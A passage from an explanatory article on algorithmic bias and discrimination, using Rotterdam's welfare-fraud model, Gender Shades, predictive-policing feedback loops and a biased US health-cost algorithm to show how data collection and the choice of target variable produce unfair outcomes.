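# Algorithmic bias and discrimination in AI: how they arise, how fairness is measured, and how ethics review tries to catch them

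## What it means for an AI system to discriminate

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats groups of people, or in how often it makes mistakes about them. Employers, banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use such systems to rank and sort people, so bias can affect who gets an interview, a loan or a visit from a fraud investigator. Discrimination is narrower than bias and means wrongful or unlawful disadvantage that people suffer because of a protected characteristic (a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment), or through a practice that burdens people who share such a characteristic without adequate justification. Race and gender get particular attention because, as *Relative notions of fairness* explains, many societies have organised themselves around them. People shut out of jobs on these grounds have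 tended to be shut out of education, credit and housing too.

### One person and one score

In 2021 the city of Rotterdam investigated a welfare recipient named Ceelie for fraud because its risk-scoring algorithm had flagged her. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators found no wrongdoing but took more than five months to close the case, PS News (2023) reported. The city had used the algorithm since 2017. It later gave the code and model file to journalists, which allowed Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, to analyze the system.

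Like most such systems, Rotterdam's began with *training data*, the records of past cases in which a learning program looks for patterns. The city used records of 12,707 earlier investigations. Each record carried a *target*, or *label*, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. Here the label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and honest mistakes counted as fraud. The *input variables* are the facts the model receives about each person. Rotterdam used 315 of them, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. From these the software built 500 small decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions. Each new tree corrected errors made by the earlier ones, and the software combined their results into a *score* between 0 and 1. The *threshold* is the score above which somebody acts. Rotterdam set it by rank and referred the highest-scoring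 10 percent for investigation, about 1,000 people in an average year.

A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. Statisticians lay out the four possibilities in a table, the *confusion matrix*. Lighthouse Reports gives two figures from internal documents that allow a rough reconstruction. About 21 percent of recipients whom the city investigated at random had broken a rule, and the model was 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If that means that flagged people turned out to have broken a rule one and a half times as often as people drawn at random, then for 10,000 recipients the table looks like this:

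| | Broke a rule | Broke no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 315 (true positives) | 685 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,785 (false negatives) | 7,215 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,100 | 7,900 | 10,000 |

Ceelie is one of the false positives. The *base rate*, the share of people for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 21 percent. Of the 7,900 people who broke no rule, the system wrongly flagged 685, a *false positive rate* of 8.7 percent. Of the 2,100 who did break one, it missed 1,785, a *false negative rate* of 85 percent. Of all those flagged, 31.5 percent were flagged correctly, which is the *positive predictive value*, and the other 68.5 percent is the *false discovery rate*. The false positive rate and the false discovery rate count the same 685 people, so a defender of the system could quote 8.7 percent and a critic 68.5 percent.

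The lower row of such a table is usually a guess, because an office that investigates only the people it flags never learns about the others. Rotterdam could estimate that row because it also drew random samples. In some systems, the false negative is the error that hurts the person scored. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the example of a loan system, where a "positive" is a recommendation to lend, so applicants worry about false negatives and lenders about false positives.

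Whether Ceelie had broken a rule was a fact at the time, so the flag was mistaken. Predictions about the future are harder to fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a score meaning that seven in ten people who receive it will reoffend. The score may be accurate even if a particular person who receives it never does. In either setting, one bad outcome proves little about bias because every imperfect model produces some bad outcomes, so evidence of bias has to come from comparison.

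### Three complaints that share a word

Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) applies the term to performance or outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate". This matches how people use the word, but it mixes statistical judgments with moral ones. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) offers a clearer starting point by defining bias as systematic deviation from some norm. Under this definition, one has to name the norm for a claim of bias to mean anything. The norms that matter most here are truth, equality between groups, and what people owe one another.

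When bias is measured against truth, it is a kind of *statistical error*. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes it from random error, which balances out on average. Rotterdam's training data is an example. About half the people in it had the fraud label, compared with 21 percent in the random sample, so a model trained on this data without correction would tend to overstate risk. If it overstated everybody's risk equally, the scores would be wrong, but the ranking would stay the same. The city would investigate the same people, and the error would leave no group worse off than another.

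A system can also treat groups unequally without making an error or wronging anyone. A licensing system that refuses every blind applicant a driver's licence treats people differently because of a disability, but it makes no error about their ability to drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* cites the philosopher Bernard Boxill for the view that the refusal is not unjust to them.

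*Wrongful discrimination* does not require a statistical error. The same entry describes a fire department that rejects all women because the vast majority of people strong enough for the job are men, and because testing applicants costs time and money. A model could apply this policy by estimating each applicant's probability of passing the strength test and rejecting everyone below one half. Even if the probabilities are correct for women and for men, so that the scores contain no systematic error, a woman who could have passed loses the job because of what is true of other women. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. The fire department is a counterexample, and it matters in practice because showing that a model is accurate does not by itself answer a complaint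 of discrimination.

A model can discriminate against a group even if it doesn't flag that group more often. Lighthouse Reports used the city of Rotterdam's model to score a synthetic dataset that resembled the city's own, and men were slightly more likely to be flagged than women. The journalists then made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Being female clearly raised the score. Other traits associated with being male had masked this effect, so counting flags by sex would not have revealed that the model penalized women for their sex. Still, the usual account of discrimination requires some comparison between people. Under that account, an official who would have treated anyone equally badly may do wrong but does not discriminate.

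How a score is used matters as much as what it contains. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university that predicts which students will do well. Students from a disadvantaged minority may be harmed if the university uses low predictions to refuse admission, but they may benefit if it uses the same code and predictions to offer tutoring.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Law and philosophy classify discrimination by how the disadvantage comes about. In 2002 a bar in a Romanian town refused to serve several Roma men, and the employee pointed to a sign stating this policy. A Romanian tribunal found that this was *direct discrimination*. A rule can be directly discriminatory even if its wording is neutral. Southern US states once used literacy tests to keep African Americans from voting, though the tests never mentioned race. Direct discrimination is usually intentional, but intention is not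 strictly necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts the case of an employer who uses criteria that are unfair to women because the criteria are convenient and he does not care about the result.

*Indirect discrimination*, which US law calls *disparate impact*, does not require a bad motive. The leading American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a North Carolina company used a written test to decide promotions and almost all its black employees failed to qualify. The Supreme Court ruled for the employees, finding that the test did not measure skills essential to the jobs and that the state had long given black children a grossly inferior education. Unequal effects alone did not decide the case, but they required the company to justify the test, which it could not do. The European Court of Human Rights similarly looks for a legitimate aim and means reasonably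 proportionate to it. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, since EU law permits it only under a limited number of exceptions, as the online text *Law* explains.

Some philosophers think "indirect discrimination" is a misnomer. Iris Marion Young would reserve "discrimination" for intentional policies and speak of oppression where institutions produce unequal outcomes. Benjamin Eidelson argues that the word implies an agent who responds to some feature of the victim, which the company in *Griggs* did not do. The best answer to these objections is that the test in *Griggs* turned a disadvantage created by segregated schools into a disadvantage at work. A model trained on the records of an unequal past can do the same even if nobody who builds it has any ill will, and a law against only intentional discrimination would miss it. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of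 AI*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' case for the doctrine, adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether an opaque model uses a protected trait, though they can still measure its results.

Rotterdam's model raised problems of both direct and indirect discrimination. Gender was one of its inputs, and when Lighthouse Reports changed only that variable in the real training data, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the threshold. This resembles direct discrimination, because sex itself changed the score. Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not inputs, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's copy of the WIRED story. But about 20 variables concerned language. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to strong. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already concluded that selecting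 people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin, and Rotterdam itself came to accept that the language variables were an unacceptable *proxy* (a measured stand-in for something else) for migrant background.

The journalists never received the fraud labels, so they could show that the model treated groups differently but not whether it was wrong about some groups more often. Higher scores for one group might reflect more rule-breaking, more intensive investigation in the past, or a pattern the model had picked up by accident.

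### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

A system causes a *harm of allocation* when it denies someone an opportunity or resource, such as a job, or imposes an undeserved burden. In Rotterdam, that burden could include a home visit in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. A *harm of representation* lies in how a system portrays a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites an image search for "doctor" that returned more pictures of men than of women. Such results can shape what people believe about who becomes a doctor, even though the search itself doesn't deny anyone a job.

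The same system can cause both allocative and representational harm. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) discusses Latanya Sweeney's finding that a search engine disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records when users searched for African American names. If a lender sees these advertisements and turns applicants down because of them, the harm is allocative. Even if no lender sees them, the advertisements still repeat a stereotype. Accuracy is not a complete defence either. Women headed 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, but whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that figure is still open to question.

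Representational harm is harder to define than allocative harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers for using "harm" to mean both a system's outputs and their effects on people, and proposes keeping the word for the effects. It then classifies the outputs. *Stereotyping* presents a trait, even a flattering one, as something that members of a group share, that sets them apart from others, and that makes them authentic members. *Demeaning* disparages a group for its difference without making that difference a test of membership. *Erasure* denies distinctions that matter socially, as when a text asserts that bisexuality does not exist. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics measures, found more measures of allocative harm (198) than of representational harm (104).

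### Where bias can enter

The right way to fix a difference between groups depends on its cause, which finding the difference does not reveal. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses more cases in women, and improves it by adding records of more women. The other builds a model to rate job applicants, finds that it rates women lower, and also adds data on more women, but nothing changes. The medical model had too few examples of women, whereas the hiring model was trained on skewed human ratings, and the added ratings were skewed in the same way.

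Their framework identifies seven sources of harm at different stages of a system's life. *Historical bias* comes from the world, even when the data records it perfectly. For example, models trained on ordinary text associate "nurse" with women. *Representation bias* arises when the data contains too little of some group; about 45 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1 percent from China. *Measurement bias* comes from poor proxies, such as using arrests to measure crime where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely. *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to people who need different ones, as when a general language tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for threats. *Learning bias* comes from the training procedure, for example when engineers shrink a model and it keeps common patterns at the expense of rare ones. *Evaluation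 bias* arises when an unsuitable test misses a model's failures; dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 percent of two common face benchmarks. *Deployment bias* arises when people use a system for something other than its purpose, as when courts use a forecast of reoffending to set sentence lengths. The categories overlap, and one system can have several of these biases at once.

Ethics boards review research proposals, impact assessments describe a system's likely effects before anyone uses it, and bias audits measure its outcomes by group, often through an outside party. Lawsuits usually come after the harm. The code for Rotterdam's model included a script to test whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status made up too large a share of the high-risk group. The city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script. It suspended the model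 in 2021, after similar internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

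## How data collection introduces bias

A model can learn to treat groups unequally from records that contain no mistakes. The records may accurately describe an unequal world, include too few people from some group, or show outcomes only for people whom an official or employer had already selected. Once a system is in use, its predictions can also determine where the next records come from. Of these problems, collecting more data reliably helps only with the shortage of people from some group.

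### Accurate records of an unequal world

Amazon once built a recruiting algorithm from ten years of résumés, most of them from men because men dominated the technology industry. The data accurately reflected past applicants, but the algorithm still favoured men disproportionately, according to Parametric Press' *The Myth of the Impartial Machine* (2019). This is an example of historical bias. A program that favours candidates who resemble the people a company used to attract or hire will reward whatever is typical of men's résumés, and it can do so without knowing anyone's sex.

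Historical bias in text depends on when the text was written. Word embeddings, for example, are numerical representations of words that a program learns from large amounts of writing. Suresh and Guttag cite research showing that embeddings learned from one decade's texts reproduce that decade's prejudices about women and ethnic minorities. A historian might want such a model, but an employer screening applicants would not. The data are equally accurate in both cases, so whether historical bias does harm depends on how the model is used.

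### Too few people from some groups

Under-representation can arise even from a careful sample. Suppose a hospital draws records at random from adults aged 18 to 40, and 5 percent of that population is pregnant. About 5 percent of the sample will be pregnant, which leaves the model few pregnant patients to learn from. Suresh and Guttag, who give this example, describe two other causes. A developer may sample the wrong population, such as Boston residents for a system that will be used in Indianapolis. Or the sample may miss people who are hard to reach, as when data on an infectious disease cover only patients ill enough for a doctor to screen them.

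The best-known evidence on under-representation comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces that each program misclassified.

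| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(Buolamwini and Gebru label these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, but the numbers in their results fit together only if they are the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong.)

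A customer who saw only the first column would have expected about nine correct answers in ten for everyone. Separate comparisons by sex and by skin type would have revealed a problem but understated it, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. Differences in photo quality might have explained the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. The researchers therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women in these portraits and none of the men or lighter women.

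The errors may come from a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data, but this is an inference, because none of the companies disclosed that data. It is plausible because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A and 86.2 percent of Adience, two standard collections of test faces. IJB-A contained 500 people, of whom about 22 were darker-skinned women. A program could have misclassified a third of these women and lost only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) examines the link more directly by measuring who appears in common face datasets and then training gender classifiers, and it identifies the imbalance in the data as a principal cause of the unequal results.

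The *Gender Shades* error rates are out of date. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a follow-up study published in 2019 found that the gaps had shrunk substantially after the companies updated their systems, especially for darker-skinned women. But the improvement may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. In face recognition, which judges whether two pictures show the same person, NIST reported in 2019 that false positive rates differed between groups by orders of magnitude, although these rates also depend on the threshold for declaring a match.

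Collecting more pictures does not fix every failure. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a 2019 test in which commercial services were consistently worse at classifying the gender of transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. A program that can answer only "male" or "female" will misclassify non-binary people however many pictures of them its developers collect.

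More recent results are harder to summarise as a single gap. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) tested widely used vision models on FHIBE, a photograph collection made by Sony AI. People who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry appeared more often among the groups on which models did worst, but the pattern varied between models. Programs that detect people in pictures did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in another collection, FACET. When the researchers compared only pictures in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone. A gap between groups in a test may therefore reflect how people were positioned in the photographs.

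Face datasets still have too few dark-skinned faces. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automated classifier to sort the faces in widely used datasets on a ten-tone scale. None had a significant share of faces in the five darkest tones, not even FACET and FairFace, which were designed for fairness tests.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Employers see only the work of people they hired, and courts observe reoffending only among people they released. Statisticians call outcome data *selective labels* when an earlier decision determined whose outcomes are known.

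Selective labels distort comparisons between groups when each group was selected differently. Suppose 10 percent of people in each of two groups break a benefit rule. Investigators check people in the first group at random and people in the second only after a tip-off, and 40 percent of tip-offs are correct. The files will show a violation rate of 10 percent for the first group and 40 percent for the second. Every entry is correct, yet a model trained on these files will rate the second group as four times as risky, unless the files also record which checks followed a tip-off. Selection can also make a group look safer than it is. If loan officers approved only those minority applicants whose finances were outstanding, the minority's repayment record would look excellent but would not be evidence of how its ordinary applicants would repay.

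Police data have a similar flaw because officers record crime where they patrol. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with drug use they estimated from a national health survey. Arrests were about 200 times as frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, whereas estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. National survey data may not fit one city perfectly, and, as Lum acknowledges in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live. But only a very large error could explain a 200-fold difference.

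Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to black residents' locations at roughly twice the rate for white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. Its only inputs were the type, place and time of past crimes. In Oakland, the location of past arrests was enough to produce the disparity, although PredPol has argued that leaving out race prevents civil rights violations (The Markup, 2021). In Mic's article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company responded to the study by saying that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Oakland results show what the algorithm does with skewed records, but they do not measure the effect of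 PredPol's forecasts in any real city.

### When predictions choose the next data

Selective labels cause more trouble when a model's output determines which cases are selected next. Suppose a benefits office has two districts, A and B, in which exactly 10 percent of recipients commit fraud. The office makes 100 checks, arbitrarily split into 60 in A and 40 in B, so it can expect to find six cases in A and four in B. If the finds match expectations and the office divides each later round of 100 checks in proportion to them, the split stays at 60/40, and each round appears to confirm that A has more fraud.

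A more aggressive office might send all 100 checks to District A, the "worse" district, and none to B. It would expect ten finds in A and make none in B, and with no data from B it would not discover its mistake.

When checks are split 60/40 between A and B, dividing finds by checks reveals the error, because six finds in 60 checks and four in 40 are both 10 percent. If all 100 checks go to A, B's rate can't be calculated because there are no checks to divide by.

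In practice the finds vary by luck, and *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how this affects patrols over time. It represents the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. When crime rates are equal, each colour's share eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts, not on the crime rate. If the records start with six finds in district A and four in district B, A's long-run share follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. Its mean is 60 percent, so the 60/40 split persists only on average, and there is about a one in four chance that B ends up with more than half the patrols.

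Unequal rates produce a worse result. Let *p* be the current share of balls for A, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each district. The next new ball belongs to A with probability

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

When *a* is smaller than *b*, this probability is always below *p*, so A's share tends to shrink until nothing remains. With rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52 percent of them, but the urn eventually gives B all of them. Ensign and colleagues got the same result when they simulated two Oakland areas using drug-use estimates. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols but ended up with 100 percent. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

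Lum and Isaac obtained a milder version with PredPol's algorithm. They assumed officers would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the additional crimes back into it. Its forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. Because the 20 percent is assumed, the simulation illustrates the mechanism but cannot establish how strong it is in practice. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) draws a parallel with hiring, where a tool that learns from past hires influences who is hired next, and those people become its later training data.

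Ensign and colleagues also propose filtering the data that goes into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. The filter discards a larger share of finds from districts that officers visit more often. In the benefits example, the office would discard 60 percent of its finds in A and 40 percent of those in B, which leaves an expected 2.4 in each. In simulations, this correction brought patrols close to the right proportions. However, it relies on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search harder in one district than in the other, the remaining records are still skewed.

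### What more data can fix

More data fixes under-representation because the missing information exists and the developers have too little of it. The hypothetical heart-attack model improved because more women's records make the signs of their heart attacks easier to separate from chance. The new records must still measure the right thing, so more data doesn't help if, for example, the developers chose the wrong outcome to predict.

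Collecting more data does not correct historical bias, because the additional records describe the same unequal world. Another ten years of résumés from an industry dominated by men would have given Amazon's algorithm more evidence for preferring men. Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers can instead deliberately over-sample or under-sample, so that the training data no longer mirror the past. Somebody then has to decide what the data should look like, which collecting more records cannot settle.

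When labels are selective, collecting more data makes the biased estimate more precise without correcting it. Ten times as many files in the tip-off example would still show rates of 10 and 40 percent. The office needs outcomes for people it would not otherwise have selected, which is why Rotterdam's random sample was so informative. But random fraud checks intrude on people whom nobody suspects, a bank that lends at random will lose money, and a court could hardly release defendants at random to improve its statistics. Feedback loops also require random samples, or a correction like Ensign's, because each new round of records otherwise reflects the earlier choice of where to look.

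### Who supplies the missing data

Developers have usually taken pictures of people from the internet without asking them. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other image datasets used to test fairness. They found any mention of consent for only four, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators. A developer who wants to check a model for bias may therefore have to choose between using people's faces without permission and not checking at all.

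Collecting more pictures of an under-represented group can also expose it to further harm. Buolamwini and Gebru note that African Americans were scarce in the face benchmarks but more likely than others to be the subject of police face searches. Better training data might spare some of them a false match, but it would also make surveillance of all of them more effective. Xiang and colleagues warn of this "hypervisibility" and give an example of how to avoid it. Face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced the gap to greater variety in hairstyles. A developer could make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more pictures of this group.

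FHIBE, which Sony AI released in 2025, is an attempt to collect such data properly. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants signed consent forms covering the use of their biometric data, and they described their own ancestry, pronouns and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a picture. Sony AI asked the recruiting companies to pay participants at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment was twelve times that. Staff painted over bystanders and licence plates, and published data on disability and pregnancy only as totals.

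Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony then removes their pictures, issues a new version of the dataset and tells every user to delete the old one, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Withdrawal cannot undo software that others have already built with the data. The consent process warned participants that someone might misuse their pictures for deepfakes. About 72 percent of the images come from lower-middle-income economies. High pay does not entirely settle the worry about exploitation, because a person who badly needs the money may accept a lasting privacy risk that a richer person would refuse.

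Datasets collected with consent can still be unbalanced. FHIBE, for example, under-represents older people and people with lighter skin. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part.

Cost is the greatest obstacle to doing this on a larger scale. Sony AI paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, just over a third of which reached the published dataset, and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each published picture, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $10.75 a picture for collection alone, a set the size of ImageNet's 1.2 million images would cost nearly $13 million. FHIBE's terms also forbid its use for training, except to develop methods of detecting or reducing bias. Developers can use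 it to find that a model fails on some group, but they must get the pictures to train a better one elsewhere.

### Recording how data were gathered

Users of a dataset can look for these problems only if they know how it was made. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a *datasheet*, like the document that accompanies an electronic component. Its questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. In the collection section, the creators explain how they drew the sample, whom they paid and how much, whether an ethics board reviewed the work, and whether people consented and can withdraw consent. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, and creators should read them before collecting data, while they can still change the plan.

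In a datasheet for Rotterdam's investigation records, an honest answer about sampling would have to explain how the city chose whom to investigate. A later user could spot selective labels from that answer, but would also need to know how many people in each group the city could have investigated to correct for them. Gebru and colleagues stress that a datasheet does not prove that its contents are true. A creator who has not noticed a bias is also unlikely to report it.

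*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset in their registries. Documentation in public repositories has fallen well short of this. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets. Of these, 95 described past uses of the dataset, but only 53 explained how its creators had acquired the data, and one mentioned an ethics review. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information about consent, and none had an analysis of how the data might affect those people.

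## How the choice of target and input variables introduces bias

A dataset can cover every group evenly and still not record the outcome its users care about. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may only have records of what it spent on them, and an employer looking for talent has records of whom it hired before. Developers therefore train the model on a proxy for the outcome they want to predict. If the gap between the proxy and the real outcome is wider for one group than for another, a model can predict the proxy accurately and still discriminate.

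Some proxies are hard to avoid. Nobody can observe all crime, so courts and researchers use arrests as a proxy. Arrests are the usual standard for evaluating the criminal risk score COMPAS. Institutions use other proxies for convenience. For example, they could assess patients' health needs in detail but often do not, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

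The choice of target can also determine what counts as good or bad. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will be late more often because of traffic jams, even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. The British welfare ministry, like Rotterdam, used a target that mixed fraud with honest mistakes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that investigations later found the ministry's algorithm made more errors for some groups, with differences by age and disability.

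### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to select patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and later health data for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, excluding race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

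Cost seemed a reasonable choice. The programme existed partly to save money, and Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost data are widely available and need no cleaning. The predictions were also accurate for both groups. The scores were roughly *calibrated* for cost, meaning that patients with the same score went on to have similar costs whatever their race. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

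The scores were not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare and mistrust of doctors, and to discrimination by doctors. Even a perfect forecast of costs would therefore have underrated Black patients' illness.

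The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
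| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The switch also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

The same article also gives a larger, better-known estimate, that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That estimate comes from a simulation rather than a new model. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. They used patients' actual conditions in the year the algorithm was forecasting, data that would not be available when making a real forecast, so the 26.7 percent is a better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

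Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers and the developer planned to include improvements in a later version of the product. The article shows that the new target worked on the developer's data, but it does not establish that hospitals ever received it.

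### Recorded diagnoses as a proxy for disease

Replacing cost with illness does not remove the measurement problem, because medical records contain only diagnosed illnesses. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured what such records miss among 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among participants whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19 percent had no record of the condition. The equivalent figure was 32 percent for chronic kidney disease and 62 percent for anaemia.

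The researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, then used each to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. With the same inputs and number of tests, the models trained on diagnoses found 23 to 29 percent fewer people with disease-range results. Checking models against later diagnoses could hide this failure. Among anaemia models of one type, the model that best predicted future diagnoses was the worst at detecting low haemoglobin at enrolment.

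The groups disadvantaged by gaps in the records varied by condition. Within five years, doctors had recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants than in white ones, by 14 percentage points, and more often in the most deprived participants than in the least deprived. After adjustment for other characteristics, doctors were slower to record diabetes in non-white participants. A developer who assumed that doctors under-diagnose every disadvantaged group would have corrected the anaemia data in the wrong direction.

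However, a single blood test does not establish a diagnosis. When UK Biobank retested 452 people who still had no record of anaemia, only 26 percent remained in the disease range, so some of the apparent misses were borderline or temporary.

Developers can check a target by measuring the real outcome for a small subset of people, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) suggest in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a related method on the health-cost case. With a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, the method could identify the least biased of the three targets in the table above.

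### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

The algorithm Obermeyer studied did not use race. Researchers call this approach *fairness through unawareness*. Developers remove a protected characteristic from the model's inputs, hoping to prevent discrimination based on it. The approach fails when the remaining variables reveal the characteristic.

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans. The groups are equally creditworthy, but loan officers have approved 80 percent of applicants from A and 40 percent from B, regardless of where they lived. The bank removes group membership from the data and trains a model to predict past approvals from postcode alone.

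| Postcode | Group A | Group B | Past approvals | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 320 + 40 = 360 | 72% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 80 + 160 = 240 | 48% |

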